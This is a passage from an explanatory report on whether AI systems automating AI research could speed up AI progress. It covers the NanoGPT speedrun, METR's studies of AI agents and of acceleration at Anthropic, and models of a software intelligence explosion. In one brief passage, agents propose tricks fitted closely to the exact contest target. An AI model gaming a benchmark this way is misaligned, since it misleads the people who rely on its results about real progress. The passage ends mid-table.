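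Whether more researchers could make up for crowding and scarce compute depends on the innovation. Small experiments are enough to show that the transformer is better than older designs, but they would not have shown that companies were making their models too large for the amount of training text. AI researchers might find better ways to predict such problems, but they would still need some large runs to check their predictions.

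Choosing experiments better is a more certain gain, though a limited one. Suppose one idea in ten works. If better judgement raised that to one in five, researchers would find twice as many improvements with the same chips, but even perfect judgement could raise the number only tenfold. Stopping hopeless experiments early would save more compute. To gain more than this, AI researchers would have to think of better ideas.

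Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times as fast. The survey is small and its answers are guesses, but it suggests that differences in ability matter, and Whitfill and Wu count all employees equally. More capable researchers might make better use of scarce compute than a larger number of average ones.

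Davidson gives two further reasons for expecting a higher σ than in manufacturing. First, economists usually find higher values over longer periods, perhaps because people invent new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days. Second, there are several ways to improve AI, such as better data or better software around a model, and only one of them has to work without much computation. But these ways would have to offer large gains of their own, and companies still spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they have not yet found an easy substitute for compute.

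His own estimate of σ is between about 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible. He bases that judgement on talking to AI researchers and thinking through what they could do with unlimited help. At the bottom of his range, progress could still become up to 32 times as fast, before any allowance for crowding. He thinks compute would be unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. The table suggests that scarce compute would start to slow research fairly early, since a thousand times as many researchers would raise research effort 10-fold if σ is 0.83, compared with 32-fold if σ is 1.

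Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite these limits. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

AI companies are adding hardware. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its compute for experiments also tripled, the ceiling on research effort would triple too, from 5.7 to 17 times the original level when σ is 0.71. Progress could then keep speeding up for longer, but it would depend on how quickly the company could get more chips.

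## What happens when more effort goes into a single problem?

Estimates for a whole field mix the effects of more researchers with those of more hardware. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, comes closer to separating them. Every training run uses the same chips, so faster times have to come from better methods. Dozens of people have worked on this one problem since 2024, and AI agents, which write and test code without step-by-step instructions, have recently joined them.

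### The contest and its records

*Modded-NanoGPT*, by the contest's founder, Jordan (2024), sets contestants the single goal of training a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss, or error in predicting the next word, falls to 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text. They may change the network, the training procedure and the code, but not the text. Because results vary from run to run, a record also needs enough repeated runs to show that it is unlikely to be luck.

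The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2. By March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes.

| Records | Period | Training time | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | May–November 2024 | 45 to 5.0 minutes | 18% |
| 12 to 20 | November 2024–January 2025 | 5.0 to 3.0 minutes | 6% |
| 21 to 77 | February 2025–March 2026 | 3.0 to 1.4 minutes | 1.3% |

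Much of the early progress came from ideas that researchers elsewhere already knew. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, sorted the 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques that contestants imported unchanged made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted techniques multiplied the speed by a further 3.0, and new inventions by only 1.6. Just one of the first 20 records came from a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

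In its July 2026 study *Expenditure horizon*, METR also estimated how much work the records took, by interviewing two leading contributors and having an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. The total was about 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. Each 1% cut in training time cost about $200 of labour before record 19 and has cost about $2,500 since then.

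This twelvefold rise exaggerates how much harder the problem became, because the early figure leaves out the outside research that contestants borrowed. METR estimates that inventing a technique takes about eight times as much work per 1% gain as importing one, so most of the rise could come from the switch to original work.

The later records brought smaller gains than those of 2024 and took more work for each 1%. But since January 2025, neither the size of the gains nor the work behind them has shown a clear trend. In the Jones model, this would mean that idea difficulty, β, was about zero while training speed doubled. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors it interviewed thought that ideas were running out, but that their own tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

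The estimates of hours are also too rough to rule out a moderate β. With β at 0.5, the hours needed for each 1% gain would have risen by 41% over that doubling. The AI model's estimates could easily have missed such a rise, because the model had access to the code that worked but little of what had failed. Its estimate for one record was about seven hours, while the contributor reported spending 40.

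The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes until the middle of 2025, then fell by a fifth within three months. In a comment on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the person behind most of those gains called them "pretty surface level" and said they had looked at language models for only six months, in their spare time. Progress had probably stalled earlier at least in part because too few people were trying, not because there were too few ideas.

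### The 700-fold figure

Cunningham and colleagues report a much larger gain over a longer period, with the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss falling about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This appears to be Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware. METR says the estimate includes methods that let a chip do more operations per second, such as less precise arithmetic.

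Those methods save time without reducing computation, so they do not strictly count as algorithmic efficiency. According to METR, Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both estimate that the number of operations fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a 27- to 41-fold reduction, which leaves a factor of roughly 20 for other causes.

Better data could change the total again. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates a gain of about 30-fold without data improvements and about 300-fold with better text and better use of it. He considers the larger figure hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI disclosed so little about how it trained GPT-2. Karpathy's own figure, quoted by Willison (2026), is a 600-fold fall in cost, from $43,000 to $73. That figure also includes the fall in the price of computation, which Gundlach estimates was about tenfold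 between 2019 and 2024.

These complications matter less within the contest, because the original program already used the chips well and the text has stayed the same. Gundlach calculates that methods other than reducing the number of operations contributed only about a 1.1-fold speed-up.

### People and AI agents on the same budget

METR then compared human contributors with AI agents. It gave agents running on six models the program behind record 78, which trained in about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. The budget covered the AI model and its experiments, which could run on 32 chips at once. The researchers reran the agents' solutions many times, because an agent that tests hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by chance.

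An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people would achieve the same gain as the agent. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no gains that held up in the reruns, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut training time by about 1.5% and 1%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have cut it by about 4% with the same $10,000. The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but their gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so going from $4,000 to $8,000 helped about as much as going from $500 to $1,000.

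The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked a faster way to load data that GPT-5.5 found. But GPT-5.5 also tried about 650 variants, most with only small adjustments to settings. Both agents proposed tricks that worked only because they were closely fitted to the exact target.

The horizons depend heavily on what human work costs:

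| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost is probably above $2,500. One contributor with 18 records reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion, which METR left out. That adds about 28 hours per record, more than the 24-hour average for the records in the interviews. The comparison also disadvantages the agents because experiments made up 70% to 90% of their costs in most runs, while the human figure excludes computing. The interviewed contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

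METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on progress in the contest, but the study did not measure people working with AI, who could do better than either does alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that the study also did not include Opus 5 and other recent models. Wang (2026) posted in June that AI-driven work by the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That 3% gain would be twice as large as Opus 4.8's, but a social media post is weak evidence.

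### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents start quickly and then fall behind. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. An AI agent picks faster for the same money but reaches only the lower branches. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the Jones model, their equation is:

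improvements left = s · e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − s) · e^(−p·x)

Here s is the share of improvements the agent can find, x is spending on people, and y is spending on the agent. People find improvements at rate p per unit of money, and the agent finds them at rate q. The first term covers the easy improvements, which both can find, and the second covers the hard ones, which only people can find.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and finds them five times as fast as people do (p is 0.1 and q is 0.5). The table gives the share of all improvements that people and the agent would each find alone.

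| Units of money | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 18% |
| 5 | 37% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

People overtake the agent at about 4.4 units, which is its expenditure horizon in this example. With a larger budget, a company would do best to spend the first two units on the agent and the rest on people. Spending another two units on the agent would find a further 9% of the improvements, while spending them on people would find 14%. After about ten units, running the same agent again achieves almost nothing. If a new model can then reach 60% of the improvements, the company gets another burst of progress, worth up to 20% of the original total, before returns fall sharply again.

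The Jones model has no such ceiling. It summarises the state of a technology in one number, its efficiency, and each further gain becomes gradually harder regardless of who made the earlier ones. In the apple-picking model, the difficulty depends on who made the earlier gains. An agent may still find easy improvements in a program that people have worked on for years, but it will find few in an equally fast program that a similar agent has already worked on.

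If Cunningham and Shetty are right, forecasters cannot simply apply returns measured on human researchers to AI agents. People's returns would follow the Jones model, while an agent's would fall much faster. The difference would be hard to see while companies release better models every few months, because many small bursts look like smooth progress, but it would matter a great deal if the next model were slow to arrive. In the apple-picking model, AI could still sustain its own progress, but only if enough improvements lie just above each generation's reach to make the next generation sufficiently better.

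The contest only partly supports the model. As the model predicts, older agents gained nothing and newer ones gained something. But the newer agents' gains tapered off gradually, without an obvious ceiling.

A larger experiment fits the model better. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents working on a separate branch of the contest, where only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model during training) and related settings may change. The goal is to use as few training steps as possible. Over two weeks, agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs. After two rounds they had reached about 3,040 steps, and people had moved ahead. In a further round they built on newer human methods and reached 2,930, against a human baseline of 2,990. When the team allowed only new ideas, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

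These agents needed human ideas to keep improving, and new human ideas gave them more to do. So what an agent can achieve is not entirely fixed between model releases, as long as people keep working too. Cunningham and Shetty leave this second effect, of human ideas giving agents more to do, out of their equation.

### Is Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up due to effort or ability?

Anthropic, which makes the Opus models, has its models speed up code that trains a small AI model. By its own account, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, or from about 1.6 doublings to 5.7.

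The rise mainly reflects greater ability, because the two figures come from different models on the same task. To measure returns to effort, Anthropic would have to give one model increasing amounts of time or money and record how much each increase improved the result. If the newer model also used more computation, some of the rise came from effort, but the two figures alone aren't enough to work out how much.

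A 52-fold gain also depends on how much room there was for improvement. In the speedrun, the first 20 records made training 15 times as fast within eight months, mostly with known techniques. Karpathy had an agent work for two days on a similar program of his own. Cunningham and Shetty report that it tried about 700 changes, kept about 20 and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. On the heavily optimised speedrun program, Opus 4.8 achieved a 1.5% improvement. Anthropic's result is good evidence that its models have become much better at this kind of work, but it does not mean they could make the company's own training 52 times as efficient.

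Models can also reuse memorized solutions rather than discover new ones. When METR started agents from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 explicitly applied improvements that people had made later, so METR excluded those runs. Reusing known improvements still takes some skill. In 2025, agents struggled to reproduce known records even with detailed hints, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*.

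### What can one small contest show about the field?

The speedrun can produce ideas that are useful elsewhere. Its best-known invention is Muon, an optimizer that cut training time by 21% in October 2024. METR notes that developers later used it for large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Jordan also tried the speedrun's October 2024 methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as large as the speedrun's model. Karpathy's version had cost 2.5 times as much to match the large GPT-2. On the small model, the methods were between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the baseline, so most of the gain carried over to the larger one, though Jordan expects that some of the techniques would not work at larger scale.

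In other respects the contest is easier than research at an AI company. A training run takes less than two minutes, while testing an idea for a leading model may cost millions of dollars. Agents should do better when they can check their work so quickly and cheaply, so their small gains in the speedrun are more discouraging than they look. However, Cunningham and Shetty suspect that initial training is among the hardest parts of AI development for agents to improve, and that there are more easy gains in areas such as prompting.

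The rules also bar contestants from using better text, post-training or larger models, which are some of the main ways the field has advanced. And a fixed task may have a minimum training time. If 10 of the remaining 80 seconds were unavoidable, training could become at most eight times as fast, and each percentage gain would get harder as the record approached that limit. An analyst would then estimate a high β from the contest even if AI companies, which can change the model, the data and the goal, still had plenty of room to improve. Gundlach expects the contest to reach its limits eventually, but thinks training efficiency could first improve by several more orders of magnitude, especially if contestants could make larger changes to the network.

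## Has AI assistance already made AI progress accelerate?

Agents working alone have achieved little in the speedrun, but AI companies mostly use AI systems to help their own staff. This has probably already sped up progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the increase to AI. However, much of the evidence is secret, and a doubled pace does not show that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

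### How much of the research do AI systems do?

AI companies report a large rise in AI's share of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, and that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. The Decoder cautions that the real productivity gain is unclear. Longer or less useful code would also raise the amount added per day.

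Writing code is also only part of research. Anthropic separately estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads", with people supervising. The estimate for August was 26%, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic said in its announcement that the share had been under 1% in February and that its own models had made the ratings.

Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference", meaning AI systems that write code for its staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. Without the starting value, outsiders can't tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

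Staff also report large gains in their own productivity. Anthropic's researchers estimated a roughly 4-fold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. In October, users of the company's most capable unreleased model reported an average gain of about 12-fold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The October figure came from informal polls on the office messaging system. METR considers it very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much. In METR's own survey of technical workers, respondents reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold.

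### Has the pace of progress doubled?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computation, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

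The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure, which are that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's overall judgement is about 2, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

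Anthropic's estimates have moved towards the same figure. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was also plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds two estimates from the reports Anthropic published with new models that autumn: at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 with Haiku 5.5.

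METR's estimate is higher than the last of these because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi notes that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change in the trend. The newest models make that explanation harder to defend, but nobody outside the company can test them.

Few people expected a doubling so soon. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi. In a 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) gave 8%.

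### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, progress without AI assistance would be about 1.2 times as fast as it was before October 2025. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

Progress can speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. People could have developed those models without AI assistance. A speedup caused by a new kind of model would look the same on a graph as one caused by AI assistance.

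METR's attribution therefore depends on what it saw inside the company, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR took no payment for the assessment and was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to rely heavily on its judgement. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the tests mostly use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and so could exaggerate the improvement in other work.

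The companies themselves are confident that AI is speeding up their research but less sure by how much. In September, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI systems were doing a growing part of the work on their successors, and he urged all AI companies to slow their development. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes a reply to METR's assessment from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, but this doesn't show how much faster its research is now.

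### Test scores and algorithmic efficiency

Test scores also rise when companies use more compute, so a doubling in the rate at which scores improve doesn't necessarily mean that the rate of algorithmic progress has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of training compute raises the ECI by about 4.5 points, and assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same.

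Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the cited long-run trend, and efficiency grows 3-fold. Compute adds about 10 points a year and efficiency about 7, for a total of 17. If the total doubled to 34 while compute grew no faster, efficiency would have to add 24 points a year, a 40-fold gain. At the bottom of METR's range, where scores rise 1.3 times as fast as before, efficiency would have to grow about 6.5-fold a year.

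A 40-fold annual gain would be four times Ho's guess of 10-fold, which already includes post-training. Efficiency may be rising that quickly, at least on well-defined tasks. But scores could also have risen because models spend more computation on each question, or because companies train them on problems that resemble the tests. METR's result is good evidence that something other than training compute is improving Anthropic's models faster than before, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving.

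### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if human labour and training compute stopped growing. Their condition multiplies the three steps by which a gain in efficiency leads to further gains:

r · u · s > 1

Here r is the returns to research, u is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and s is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.72).

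They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They use 6.5 for s, based on the relationship between training compute and ECI scores. The condition then requires u to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

In this calibration, a doubling of efficiency raises the ECI by 4.5 points. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, 4.5 points double it. With r at 1, that is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to keep up this pace.

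To estimate the actual value of u, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI made no difference to research productivity at the earlier date, when studies had not clearly found any benefit. They then use the 4-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required research productivity to rise nearly 12-fold.

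They think even 9% is probably too high. The 4-fold gain is what staff reported about their own work, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an earlier assessment of Anthropic, points to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Research also needs computation, so if staff account for a third of research spending and only their work became four times as productive, total effort would have risen by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

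| Assumed rise over 16 ECI points | Rise in research effort per point |
|---|---|
| Research effort quadruples | 9% |
| Research effort doubles | 4% |
| Staff productivity quadruples, with staff a third of spending | 3% |

A different method also puts u below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying the value of one ECI point, measured in additional copies of an AI researcher, by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. The top of their range for that value is about 35% more copies. Even at that value, companies would have to spend about half of their research budgets on running AI researchers for u to reach 0.15. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

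The most doubtful assumption behind the conclusion that the feedback is too weak is probably that r equals 1. If efficiency rises 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and effort still triples, r is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, roughly what the staff's estimate implies. If efficiency rises 10-fold, as Ho guesses, the threshold is about 7%. The conclusion therefore depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress that could easily be too low. The value of s is also uncertain because it comes from data on training compute. Growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency may not affect capability equally if many algorithmic gains depend on scale.

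### How a weak feedback can double the pace

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress while companies keep adding staff and chips, so these calculations need not contradict METR's finding. Suppose growth in staff and experimental compute alone would double efficiency once a year. If each ECI point adds 9% to effort, r · u · s is about 0.56. One doubling of efficiency then makes AI researchers useful enough to produce another 0.56 of a doubling, which leads to a further 0.31, then 0.18, and so on. The total approaches 2.3 doublings a year.

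The pace would then stay at 2.3 doublings a year as long as staff and experimental compute kept growing, and would fall if they stopped. If research effort had only doubled over the 16 points, r · u · s would be 0.28 and the pace would approach 1.4 doublings a year. These examples leave out growth in training compute, which also makes AI researchers more capable. If r · u · s reached 1, the series would have no finite total, and progress could sustain itself on fixed inputs.

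Feedback below the threshold could thus roughly double the pace, but the early stages of a self-sustaining acceleration could look the same. METR sees no obstacles to still faster acceleration and infers that the risk of it is significant, which is a weaker claim than saying that progress would accelerate on fixed hardware.

Progress could also accelerate in some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help optimise algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. AI systems might become much better at problems with checkable answers, and so improve algorithms faster and faster, without becoming much better at messier work. METR's finding covers only well-defined tasks, so it is consistent with such a narrow acceleration.

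### Is the feedback getting stronger?

Cunningham and colleagues expect u to have risen, because a model has to reach a certain level before it is much use to a researcher. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A recent rise might not show up in an average over 16 points. If productivity reached 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points and 4 times its starting level over the last six, each early point raised it by 4% and each later one by 18%. The average would still be 9%, but the feedback would already have passed the threshold.

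There is some evidence of such a rise. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference also suggests that its researchers find AI systems much more useful than before. If Anthropic's staff doubled their productivity when they moved from Mythos 5 to the latest internal model, the feedback passed the threshold with that upgrade unless the newer model was at least 4.5 ECI points better. But the productivity figure comes from the same polls that METR considers very weak evidence, and none of these figures measures research effort directly.

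In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold does not necessarily satisfy Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which depends on how fast AI assistance is increasing.

### Diminishing returns or a delay?

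The pace of progress has risen much less than the companies' figures for AI use. This could mean that additional research effort has steeply diminishing returns. If a 12-fold rise in effort only doubled the rate of progress, the crowding exponent λ would be about 0.28, even lower than the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for chess. But if staff productivity rose 12-fold and staff account for a third of research spending, total effort rose only 2.3-fold. A doubled pace would then imply fairly mild crowding, with a λ of about 0.84. Both calculations use the pace of capability gains to measure the pace of research, and the polls could be badly wrong, so the evidence is consistent with either steep or mild diminishing returns.

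The other reading is that much of the new effort has not had time to produce visible results. The latest unreleased models at Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Much of the research behind them must have happened earlier in the year, when Claude led a far smaller share of the work than it did in August. Companies also have to change how they work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review now limits the pace.

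Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the working week writing code, 20% reviewing it and 40% on other things. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the same work takes 64% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.6. The engineer still can't produce eight times as much useful code, because each new piece needs review. If AI later takes over the review as well, part of the missing gain arrives after a delay, but the shortfall lasts if only people can review code reliably.

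METR's assessment somewhat supports the second reading. METR found no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of ideas, computation or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the detailed analysis.

If a company holds its use of AI and other inputs steady for a while, the faster pace should fade under the diminishing-returns reading, as the larger effort uses up the easier ideas, but keep rising for several months under the delay reading, as work already under way reaches new models. Companies have so far increased AI use, staff and experimental compute together, so test scores can't show which reading is right.

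Better records would help even without such a pause, especially monthly figures for algorithmic efficiency, measured at several fixed scales of training, alongside spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also propose randomised trials that give some researchers a more capable model and compare their output with that of the others, which would measure u directly. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

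Anthropic already has many of these records. METR saw Anthropic's past figures for algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. McCandlish said in November that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, though Anthropic planned to release its own analysis within weeks.

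## How far could acceleration go before returns fall?

A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would eventually have to end, because no program could do an expert's work with the computing power of a pocket calculator. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate how much AI could improve before that happened. They put the chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli asks whether progress would keep accelerating at all, and finds the evidence almost evenly balanced.

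### The jump and the feedback after it

Davidson and Houlden begin their simulations when a company fully automates its AI research. They assume that the company gets no more chips after that and that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour.

Thirty times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would speed up progress by far less than 900 times. In Davidson and Houlden's model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the crowding exponent λ is 0.6. The extra researchers then raise the pace 2.8-fold (30^(0.6 × 0.5)). Faster thinking causes no crowding, so it raises the pace another 5.5-fold (30^0.5). The combined speed-up is about 15-fold, and small surveys of AI researchers imply between 10- and 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower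 median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will probably have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

After the jump, the returns to research, r, determine whether progress speeds up further. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
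| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up easy gains before 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is above the threshold of 1 only because these rough adjustments happen to offset each other. It would be about 0.8 without the adjustment for post-training and about 2.1 without the one for new scales of hardware.

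Davidson and Houlden therefore let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, or from a third of the median to three times the median. About 58% of that range lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use. Their conclusion that progress would probably keep accelerating after the jump, at least at first, follows directly from this choice of range.

### Estimating the ceiling from human learning

Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years. They also assume that the first AI system able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, and then does as much useful research per operation as a human expert. Its training would be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Because both operation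 totals are uncertain, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

People are not perfectly efficient learners either, so AI could in principle go further. Davidson and Houlden list several ways to improve on human learning and guess how much each is worth:

| Improvement on human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| More data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Time spent only on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
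| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological limits on how the brain's parts connect and learn | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning methods than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

The largest gain comes from applying Chinchilla scaling to the brain. This rule calls for about 20 training data points per parameter. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, but at one data point a second it takes in only about 10^9 in 30 years. By this standard the brain is far too big for its data, and a smaller network with more data could learn as much with less computation. Nobody knows whether this rule for language models also applies to brains.

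Multiplying the gains in the table gives a total improvement of about 7,000-fold to 90 trillion-fold, or 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the gains may overlap. Software has 6 to 16 orders of magnitude left to improve when the gap between AI training and human learning is included.

This is the weakest number in their model, as they acknowledge. Nobody has measured any of the gains, and they lower the upper limit from 14 to 10 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, on judgement alone. The range is also far beyond past experience. The largest gain they cite for a single level of performance is 100-fold in three years, for GPT-2.

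Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a similar ceiling of about 12 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 15. This is not independent support, because the paper takes its estimate of the gains beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden. It differs mainly in assuming that the AI system takes 10^29 operations to train, which puts the system one order of magnitude further behind a person in learning efficiency. The room for improvement therefore depends partly on how much computation the first automated researchers take to train. A company that automated its research with a system trained on only 10^26 operations would start two orders of magnitude closer to the limit than Davidson and Houlden assume.

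Their ceiling also describes how capable a system could become with a fixed amount of training computation. They think there could be much less room to reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable system. A company that used every gain to train the same AI researcher with less computation, instead of training a better one, might run out of improvements sooner.

### How long would progress keep accelerating?

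In the Jones model with r above 1, efficiency becomes infinite after a finite time. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by lowering r by a fixed amount each time software doubles, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress speeds up until r falls to 1 and then slows. If r starts at 1.2, the slowdown begins a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings. The table shows how much efficiency would rise before progress began to slow, for different starting values and ceilings.

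| r at the start | Ceiling 6 orders of magnitude away | 11 orders away | 16 orders away |
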